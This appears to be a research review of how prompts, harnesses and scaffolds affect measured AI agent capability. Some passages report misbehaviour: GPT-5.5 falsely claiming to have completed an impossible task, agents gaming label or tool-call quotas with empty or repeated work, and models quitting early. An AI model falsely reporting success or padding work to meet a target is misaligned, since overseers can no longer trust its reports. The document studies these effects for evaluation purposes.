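An experiment from June 2026 changed one part of the prompt at a time. It used a kind of task introduced in Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, in which an agent has to discover what a judge scores highly. The judge is a language model that scores poems against a hidden set of criteria. The agent writes instructions, another model writes poems from them, and the agent sees the judge's scores. Each scored poem uses one label from a fixed budget. At the end the agent submits its best instructions, and the judge scores poems written from them on topics the agent hasn't seen.

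Different judges give different ranges of scores, so the researchers put them all on one scale:

normalised score = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

Here S is the poet's average score with the agent's instructions, S₀ is its average with no guidance, and S₁ is its average when it is shown the hidden criteria. If S₀ is 3, S₁ is 8 and S is 5, the agent's normalised score is 0.4. A score above 1 is possible, because showing the poet the criteria doesn't guarantee the best poems.

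Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. The agent did substantially better when given a short note stating that the task could be learned from the scores. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 labels, the note alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412, on a scale where 0 is performance with no guidance and 1 is performance with full knowledge of the criteria.

The prompted agents didn't use more labels, which counts against the obvious explanation that an agent works for longer if it expects to succeed. With a budget of 10,000 labels, where the prompt also included general advice on how to search, they stopped after fewer labels than the unprompted agents and still scored higher. They used about 1.3 times as many tokens, so they apparently reasoned more about each result.

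Demanding more work had poor results. In one version, the software saved each final submission and told the agent to "work harder" and continue. In 13 of 15 runs with the largest budget, the agent eventually said it had run out of useful ideas or could improve no further. It then kept replying but stopped buying labels, with more than half the budget left on average. In another version, the agent could finish only after using 95% of its labels, and it used them up by retesting old instructions in very large batches. It also didn't help to add a long passage to the system prompt that didn't mention the particular task but urged the agent to really try and explained what that meant.

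These failures make the two Anthropic cases harder to explain by encouragement alone. In the experiment, replacing the agent with a fresh one that had its predecessor's notes, or frequently compressing its context, did extend the useful work. The second zeta-function attempt also used about 60 fresh agents, and in the AES case Claude had rebuilt its harness, so a new start may have helped more than the encouragement did.

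The full note about learnability contained both an assurance that the task could be learned and information about the scoring scale. According to the note, a near-perfect set of instructions existed, scoring around 9, and a score of around 4 was far from the best. Without this information, an agent that had reached 4 might reasonably think it had nearly finished, so any effect of the note could come from either part. A better test would give some agents only the target score and others only the assurance that the task is learnable, with the same number of tokens for both.

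The evidence also comes from a single family of tasks, in which language models judged poems against criteria that reward partial success. Such tasks give an agent many chances to make small improvements, whereas a proof may give no sign of progress until the last step. The researchers describe the results as an existence proof and plan to try the methods in more realistic work.

The experiment also doesn't test Anthropic's suggestion that training taught the model to doubt itself, because the note could equally help a model that merely lacked information. Researchers could test the suggestion directly by changing the training. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to alter what models believed about their graders, and the same method could be used with documents about how often AI systems solve hard problems. If a model trained on optimistic documents engaged with more problems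 under a plain prompt, and one trained on pessimistic documents engaged with fewer, training text would be a likely cause of the doubt.

An agent's effort can also depend on what it is told about its resources. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally cuts its work short or suggests a new session, most often when the harness shows a countdown of the remaining tokens. The company advises hiding the countdown or telling the model that it has plenty of room left. An evaluator who adds a countdown to help the agent plan could therefore lower its score.

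### Tasks that really are impossible

It is risky to tell an agent that an impossible task can be done. On everyday tasks, agents seem much more likely to continue with an impossible job than to abandon a possible one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents planning problems, some of which had no solution. The agents recognised the unsolvable problems in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly reported that a solvable problem had no plan in only one of 1,440 attempts.

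In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks. They took tasks that three strong models had completed and removed the tools that every successful run had used. A task that requires a payment, for example, can't be completed without the payment tool. The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to give a stop signal if it wasn't.

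Even GPT-5.5, which did best, went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average. Qwen3.5-9B went ahead with 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks but went ahead with 54.6% of the impossible ones, so a model that is good at completing tasks can still be poor at recognising when to stop. These figures may be slightly too high, since human checkers confirmed only about 94% of a sample of the tasks as impossible.

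This is the opposite of the AES case, and differences in training may explain both. A model's training data includes a lot about how well AES resists attack, but nothing about a planning puzzle that researchers generated for a test. And if reinforcement learning works as it did in GLM-5's reasoning stage, where a failed attempt earns a reward of zero, correctly giving up on an impossible task also earns zero. Such training never rewards stopping unless the developers include impossible tasks and reward the model for recognising them. None of these papers tests this explanation.

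An agent that continues with an impossible task may also falsely report success. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. An instruction like "Keep going until everything works" gives such an agent no acceptable way to fail.

An agent can become more willing to stop without becoming less persistent. *HERA* (2026) improved an agent's harness by testing it on pairs of tasks, one possible and one altered to make it impossible. On new tasks, correct refusals rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and completion of the possible tasks rose from 68.3% to 76.7%. The improved harness also raised correct refusals in 19 other models by an average of 15.3 points.

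In the poetry experiment, the researchers could truthfully tell the agent that high scores were possible, because they had seen how well poems scored when the poet knew the criteria. Nobody could have given Claude that assurance about the attack on AES, but a user could still truthfully say there that earlier models gave up too early, that failed attempts are acceptable and that a partial result would be useful. For the median task, a helpful line would be "A colleague has already fixed this fault in another branch without changing the tests", if that is true. If it is false and the test itself contains the mistake, the line makes an honest report of failure look like the agent's own error, which gives it a reason to fake a pass.

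## Do agents do best with the tools and scaffold they were trained on?

During reinforcement learning, an agent practises in a particular scaffold, with particular tools and a particular format for their output. It might therefore do best when tested with the same tools and the same loop of action and response, so an evaluator who runs every model in one general scaffold might underestimate them all.

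A higher score in a model's own harness isn't enough to confirm this, because that harness may simply be better for every model. Suppose model m₁ trained in harness h₁ and model m₂ in harness h₂, and let A(m, h) be a model's score in a harness on a fixed set of tasks. Adding the two models' home advantages cancels any general difference between the harnesses:

D = [A(m₁, h₁) − A(m₁, h₂)] + [A(m₂, h₂) − A(m₂, h₁)]

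In an invented example, m₁ scores 70% in its home harness, h₁, and 60% in h₂, while m₂ scores 62% in its home harness, h₂, and 66% in h₁. m₁ does 10 points better in h₁, but m₂ also does 4 points better there, so D is only 6 points. A positive D doesn't prove that training is the cause, because developers also adjust a harness to suit a finished model. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train copies of one model in different harnesses.

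### Editing tools and earlier reasoning

OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 reports significant gains from using the company's "canonical tools" where possible. For changing files it strongly recommends a tool named apply_patch, "to match the training distribution". The agent describes an edit in a special format, which for the faulty median function could look like this:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: stats.py
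@@ def median(numbers):
     s = sorted(numbers)
-    return s[len(s) // 2]
+    n = len(s)
+    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
*** End Patch
```

Other harnesses ask for the exact old text and its replacement, or let the model edit through the command line. The repair is the same in every format, but a model that has practised only one may make mistakes in another, and a grader will count a malformed edit as a failed repair. The guide gives no scores for GPT-5 with a different editing tool.

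OpenAI reports that GPT-5's score on Tau-Bench Retail, a test of customer service for an online shop, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched to a newer programming interface and passed the model's previous reasoning back with each request. OpenAI attributes the gain to the model no longer having to rebuild its plan after every tool call. That would help almost any agent, whatever its training, so the gain is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Keeping the full context isn't always best, since frequent compression extended the useful work in the poetry experiment.

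*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, reports more signs that models prefer particular tools. GPT models preferred apply_patch, while Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing and better with separate ones. Line numbers in files helped most models but caused problems for Grok. The effect of a prompt also varied by model. A target such as "make 50+ tool calls" got Claude models to check more and speculate less, but Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number.

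Gupta and colleagues call these preferences a by-product of training, but they didn't test that explanation. They also built one simple harness with small adjustments for each model family and compared its results with published scores from model cards and similar sources. In 61 of 66 cases, the published score fell within or below the 95% confidence interval of their result. The models evidently didn't need their developers' full harnesses to reach those scores, although the adjustments meant that the simple harness wasn't completely neutral.

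The most direct test of removing an editing tool found no drop in performance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 hard software repairs. With the usual tools, it solved 35 or 36. When it had to make every change through the command line instead of the file-editing tools, it solved 36 in one run and 37 in another. Opus 5 may well have been trained with a command line too, so the result doesn't rule out a drop with an unfamiliar tool.

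### Training small models in one harness

Experiments with open models let researchers control the training. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with one version of a tool format, then tested it with a changed version. With the paper's two less informative harnesses, 75% and 81% of the model's attempts failed because the tool call had an invalid format. Training in a more informative harness helped agents cope better with such changes.

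Liu and Han cite another experiment, by Thangarajah and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. The base models varied far less between harnesses, so the fine-tuning probably caused the sensitivity.

But a trained model can also do better in a different harness. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained as a personal assistant and tested on everyday tasks such as email and calendar work. The model solved 59.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and 73.9% when run in ZeroClaw, a stronger harness. So a mismatched harness can greatly reduce performance when the model can't produce valid tool calls, but once it can, the harness's general quality may matter more than whether the model was trained in it.

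### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR tested whether its general scaffolds were limiting models' performance. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. In its ReAct scaffold, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again in a simple loop. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more compare the proposals.

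METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier measurement of the model in ReAct. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample is a new set of results drawn at random, with repeats, from the original ones. Drawing thousands of these and recalculating both time horizons each time shows how much the comparison depends on the particular results. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of samples, or about half. That percentage counts samples rather than tasks, and it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Triframe was ahead in roughly 85%, which is some evidence against Codex but well below the usual standard for significance, about 97.5%.

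METR compared each developer's specialised harness with the general scaffold that seemed to suit the model best, which made the test harder for the harnesses. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 had done better with ReAct than with Triframe, while the opposite was true for GPT-5. If METR had used the same general scaffold for both models, one of the specialised harnesses might have shown a larger advantage.

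Some of the failures arose because METR's agents work alone, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, such as saving its changes to version control, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to its last step, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that extra instructions against giving up early might improve performance moderately. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

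Another caveat is that METR tested GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, the version trained specially for coding, which might be much better at using Codex. METR doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller effect could still be large. METR's earlier tests are somewhat reassuring, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code, did not do much better than in METR's own scaffolds.

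### Newer models, with repeated runs

Liu and Han's main experiment, from October 2026, extends the comparison to newer models. They ran seven models in three harnesses and, as a control, repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step. Mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and offers only a command line. OpenCode is an open-source product not tied to one model. For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 hard repairs were solved in each run.

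| Model | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Opus 5.5 did little or no better in Claude Code, its own developer's harness, than in the other two. On 391 easier repairs, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode, a lead of probably 0 to 4 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed no advantage in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three general harnesses.

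The repeated runs show that a single comparison can easily mislead. For HY4-Preview, a five-task difference between harnesses in the first run disappeared in the second. Across all the models, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared harnesses on longer AI research tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.019 higher in its developer's harness than in Claude Code, and 0.014 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code. Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.055 higher in its developer's harness and 0.046 higher in OpenCode, so most of each gain did not depend on using the developer's own harness. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did best on one set of medical tasks in Claude Code, not in OpenAI's harness, Codex.

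When a developer's harness does perform better, extra computation can be the reason. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) suggests that such harnesses may better suit how their models behave, but in its comparison Claude Code used about 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens as the general harness.

### A 28-point gap on GAIA

Larger differences appear when the scaffolds organise the work differently. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner, an actor and a rater took turns, and the rater could send the work back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out in a fresh prompt. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and gave each model three attempts at every question. These are the percentages correct on the harder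 questions (Level 2) over all attempts.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

All three Claude models did best with a rater, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 did best with a plan written in advance. In this table, Opus scored 14 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, but the paper's headline figure for that gap is 28.

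The difference comes from a software fault. During the experiment, Anthropic's API began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library couldn't read, which ended many attempts early. For Opus on Level 2, the fault hit 43 of 258 attempts with the rater scaffold and 53 with the planning scaffold, but none with ReAct. The table counts these attempts as wrong. Leaving them out raises Opus to 84% with the rater and 82% with the plan, while ReAct stays at 56%. This increases the rater's lead over ReAct from 14 points to 28, but it assumes the lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. If the fault mostly hit long attempts at difficult questions, 28 points is too high. The 14-point figure is probably too low, because some of the lost attempts would surely have succeeded.

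ReAct also had different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so Opus's low score with it may come partly from the tools and not the loop. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools. With the faulty attempts excluded, Opus's scores on those two differed by only about 1 point, while Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater and Gemini scored 11 points higher with the plan. Haiku and Gemini are therefore better evidence than Opus that the best way to organise the work varies between models.

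Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete, and all the incomplete ones involved Anthropic's models. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to save money, although the registered plan called for it to be on. Scaffolds that make a model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on. Liu and Han found a related effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent when they turned reasoning off but lost nothing in Claude Code or OpenCode.

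Starace concludes that the benefit of a multi-agent scaffold depends more on model family than on ability. METR's preliminary results show the opposite pattern, with its Claude model doing better with the simple loop and its GPT model doing better with several agents. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, and Starace's rater scaffold only loosely resembles Triframe. Still, because the pattern reversed, it isn't safe to assume that one kind of scaffold always suits a given model family.

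### Other reasons a scaffold may fit

No model in Starace's study was known to have trained in any of the scaffolds tested, so the study can't test whether familiarity caused the differences. A harness can also suit one model better than another even if neither trained in it. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system for software security work that adapts a harness to a model without changing the model. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from the harness built for it and 24.5 from one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B. The Muse-Glimmer-30B harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points.

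The cause can be as simple as a length limit. In Liu and Han's tests on 445 easier repairs, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Some of its replies reached the maximum length while it was still reasoning. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when this happened, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit appeared to help, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

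Other improvements help many models. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed a harness so that it shortened old tool results and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. When context was limited, the agent solved 72 of 169 repair tasks, up from 43, and the same changes helped three other models without adjustment. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness on GPT-5.4 that also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 73.8% with it and 70.0% with a harness that had only a command line.

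The best scaffold depends on the model, and in Starace's study it differed between model families. For small open models, good evidence shows that training in one harness can make another harder to use. For the strongest commercial models, the advantage of the developer's own harness has been too small to detect reliably, and no published comparison separates the effect of training from the effect of later tuning. A developer could separate them by training two copies of one model in different harnesses and testing both copies in both. If each copy did much better in the harness it was trained in, familiarity would be the cause, because the copies would differ in nothing else.

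## How far can a single prompting style mislead an evaluation?

An evaluation that gives every model the same prompt can still be unfair if that prompt suits some kinds of training better than others. One model's score can be too low, two models can be ranked in the wrong order, and progress over the years can look faster or slower than it was.

In this example, which uses invented figures, three models attempt the same dangerous tasks, and any model that completes at least 60% of them must get extra safeguards. There are enough tasks that chance barely affects the scores.

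| Style of prompt | Base model (2022) | Chat model (2024) | Agent (2026) | Needs safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document to continue | 62% | 48% | 45% | Base model |
| Expert persona | 20% | 61% | 55% | Chat model |
| Exam question | 30% | 64% | 66% | Chat model and agent |
| Agent's task | 5% | 41% | 78% | Agent |
| Best of the four | 62% | 64% | 78% | All three |

Each prompting style gives a different result, and each would lead an evaluator to clear at least one model that can do the tasks. The persona prompt underestimates the agent by 23 percentage points. The document prompt ranks the models in the reverse order of their best scores. Those best scores rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2026, but ability appears to have fallen by 17 points with the document prompt and risen by 73 with the agent's task.

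A model's measured score is its capability C minus the elicitation gap G, so comparing two models under one prompt gives

A₁ − A₂ = (C₁ − C₂) − (G₁ − G₂)

If a single prompting style underestimates two models by the same amount, their ranking is right even if both scores are far too low. The same is true of a trend between models from different years. But a risk threshold applies to each score separately, so a stable ranking is no evidence that a model is safely below a threshold of, say, 60%.

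### Changes of format and wording

The best-known early studies made much smaller changes than these. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and varied only details such as capital letters, the separator after a label, and whether the options were marked (A) or [A]. They measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so their tool, FormatSpread, uses half of a fixed budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst.

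Sclar and colleagues tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Some of a typical gap could be due to chance. If ten formats each had a true accuracy of 50% and were each tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the best and worst would still differ by about 5 points. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every format, which should reduce this noise.

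Format also affected how models ranked. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in about three quarters of these reversals. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so evaluators couldn't solve the problem by finding one good format for all models.

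Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 wrote thousands of paraphrases, which people checked, and the main tests used 16 instruction-tuned open models. To measure whether different instructions rank the models alike, the researchers used Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of instructions, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all instructions, and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking, and close to 0 if the rankings have almost nothing in common. In the invented example, the rank sums over the four styles are 10, 7 and 7, so W is 0.19.

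W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 for ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and from 0.63 to 0.87 for 15 harder tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by an average of 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. Each paraphrase had only 100 test questions, so chance must have reordered some closely matched models, but the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

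Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score over many paraphrases for a developer whose customers will word their requests in many different ways, and the score with the best paraphrase for a company that will tune one prompt for one product. The choice of measure can change how models compare. On the simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5 when each had its best instruction, but did worse on average. PromptEval, a method that Polo and colleagues published in 2024, estimates how a model's accuracy is distributed over many prompts, which gives an evaluator more information than either measure alone.

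### How much is due to crude scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise. If some prompts produce that form more often than others, the model's accuracy can seem to depend on the prompt even when it answers correctly just as often. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven chat models and 12 prompt templates. The researchers scored the answers in the traditional way, then had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

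On ARC-Challenge, the traditional method compared the probabilities of the answer options, and Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

The rankings also became more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates rank the models identically. The traditional method needs access to a model's probabilities, so it covers only the four open models.

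| Test | Traditional scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

This is a serious criticism of the earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks. But a language-model judge isn't always necessary. On competition mathematics, where the scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 without a judge.

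The last column makes the rankings look more stable than they are for similar models. On GPQA Diamond, the judge raised the correlation among the four open models only to 0.50. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because they were so far ahead that no rewording could change their position. This result is less reassuring for an evaluator choosing between closely matched models than for one comparing a weak model with a strong one.

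Human graders also checked 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73% of the questions, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was only 52%. So wording still affected which questions a model got right, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the total.

*JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge is a language model with its own prompt, so evaluators also have to measure how sensitive it is to that prompt's wording. Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model and got nearly the same accuracy on ARC-Challenge. This is a good check on the choice of judge, but it doesn't test the wording of the judge's instructions.

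### Changes of style

Changing the style of a prompt usually matters more than rewording it. Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a public leaderboard, typically gives all models one fixed prompt for each test. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's prompts with four alternatives on seven tests of science, mathematics and medicine. The table shows average accuracy for three of the prompts.

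| Prompt | All six models | Qwen3 4B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 60.5% | 47.8% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 70.9% |
| Same instruction, new layout | 61.4% | 49.3% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| New layout and step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 72.7% |

The new layout alone added less than a point on average, while asking for reasoning added nearly 5 more points. Two automatic methods searched for good examples to put in the prompt, and one also rewrote the instructions, but together they averaged only 0.1 points more than asking for reasoning.

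Most of the models gained a lot from reasoning, but o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, did not. HELM's prompt therefore made o3 Mini's lead look too large. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the best prompt for each model, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. The loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead is too large to fall within the margin of error, though Claude's final lead is well within it.

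Rankings changed on five of the seven tests when each model had its best prompt. Some of those changes could be chance, since several models were only a point or two apart. Ariel and colleagues found reversals using more models, but in which model gains more from reasoning rather than which scores higher.

Agent tasks can produce larger gaps. Starace, citing Pimpale and colleagues (2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the real software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The model would therefore have exceeded a 60% threshold only with high elicitation. These figures compare two levels of effort, so they don't show how much of the 29-point difference came from the prompt.

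*Frontier Lag* estimates how such losses could add up on the same test. It starts from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, applies nine changes, such as using an older model, simplifying the scaffold and removing tools, and ends at 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps are based on direct measurements from this test, and each of those three also changes the model. The 71-point drop therefore illustrates how losses could compound and is not a measured elicitation gap.

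### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a small set of tasks could replace a full benchmark, and found that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change, even though scores become hard to predict. The study did not test whether one scaffold is enough for comparing models.

Ndzomga chose the tasks using results from all scaffolds except one, then used those tasks to predict the full-benchmark results of agents in the remaining scaffold. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. The predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. An "agent" here is a model together with its scaffold. If Claude does well in one scaffold and badly in another, the two combinations are separate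 agents, and a method that ranks both correctly counts as a success.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. They analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the source of seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks. They divided the variation in results into parts, two of which matter most here. One, σ²_M, comes from differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and the other, σ²_MA, comes from particular models doing better in particular scaffolds. With a very large number of tasks, the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings would be

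ρ = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA)

ρ is 0.8 if the lasting differences between models account for four times as much variation as the fit between model and scaffold, and 0.5 if the two account for equal amounts. Hardy and colleagues' estimates, which also allow for the limited number of tasks, ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce the results of scientific papers.

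These estimates are very uncertain, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. Even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, because repeating a test in the same scaffold repeats the same bias.

The two papers are consistent, given what each one ranks. Hardy and colleagues found that the leaderboard ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold very reliably (0.94 to 0.99), which fits Ndzomga's result, but ranked the models themselves much less reliably (0.15 to 0.84). A company choosing a finished product can mostly trust such a leaderboard, but an evaluator can't use it to determine which model is more dangerous in someone else's scaffold.

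Small comparisons of scaffolds are hard to interpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 66.7% in a simple tool-calling scaffold, but fell to 40.0% and last place in a ReAct loop. But each task was worth 6.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% in one run and 86.7% in a second run with identical settings.

### Safety tests

Scaffolds seem to matter less in tests of how safely a model answers questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six leading models on four tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. The models answered either directly or in one of three scaffolds. A ReAct loop and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, while a map-reduce scaffold lowered it by 7.3 points.

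Map-reduce splits a question into parts and gives each part to a separate copy of the model. Most of the copies never received the answer options, so they treated a multiple-choice question as an open-ended one. This suggested that the format was responsible, and Gringras tested the format separately with five models. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 points on the sycophancy test, but lowered accuracy on MMLU by 9.2 points.

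The same experiment included a scaffold that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. With the format held constant, this scaffold made almost no difference. Out of 1,100 answers to multiple-choice questions, 772 were good both with and without the scaffold. Out of 1,100 answers to open questions, 837 were good with it and 843 without it.

The effect of format includes an effect of scoring, because software extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. A model's behaviour may therefore have changed by less than 20 points. If Gringras had detected refusals by looking for keywords, four of five exploratory findings in the same study would have changed, and some would have reversed. This supports Hua and colleagues' view that crude scoring can produce false results.

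The effects also differ greatly between models, which the small averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes average 1 point, but the gap between the two models' scores changed by nearly 36. The scaffold could therefore easily reverse the order of two models, even though an evaluator who read only the average would conclude that it was harmless.

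Gringras's results are compatible with the large scaffold effects on GAIA and in software repair. The safety tests consist of short questions that a model can answer without tools, so a scaffold adds little, whereas a model can hardly repair software without a working command line.

### Do stronger models depend less on the prompt?

Stronger models seem to vary less with wording. In the study by Aali and colleagues, the best alternative prompt added 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B, the weakest model, and 2.3 for o3 Mini, the strongest, perhaps partly because o3 Mini had less room to improve. But in 2023, Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads in larger and instruction-tuned models, though their scoring may have exaggerated them.

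A five-day project in 2026 looked for a link between a model's ability and its sensitivity to rewording in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. It gave 14 models 26 rewordings of a few questions and found mostly noise, with no general link. The one clear exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical made weaker models more sycophantic than stronger ones, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that difference.

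On the harder GAIA questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold when failed connections were excluded. This contradicted Starace's prediction, made before the experiment, that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

These findings are compatible. A strong model can interpret a badly worded question, but this doesn't help if the scaffold lacks a necessary tool or the format leaves no room for reasoning. As models improve, evaluations will therefore probably become less sensitive to paraphrase, but not much less sensitive to style.

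### False trends

The results from Aali and colleagues can also show how a fixed prompt distorts measured progress over time. OpenAI released the tested version of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 Mini in January 2025.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-4o | o3 Mini | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | HELM's | 61.0% | 70.9% | 9.9 points |
| Average of seven | Best for each model | 65.9% | 73.2% | 7.3 points |
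| MedCalc-Bench | HELM's | 18.8% | 34.0% | 15.2 points |
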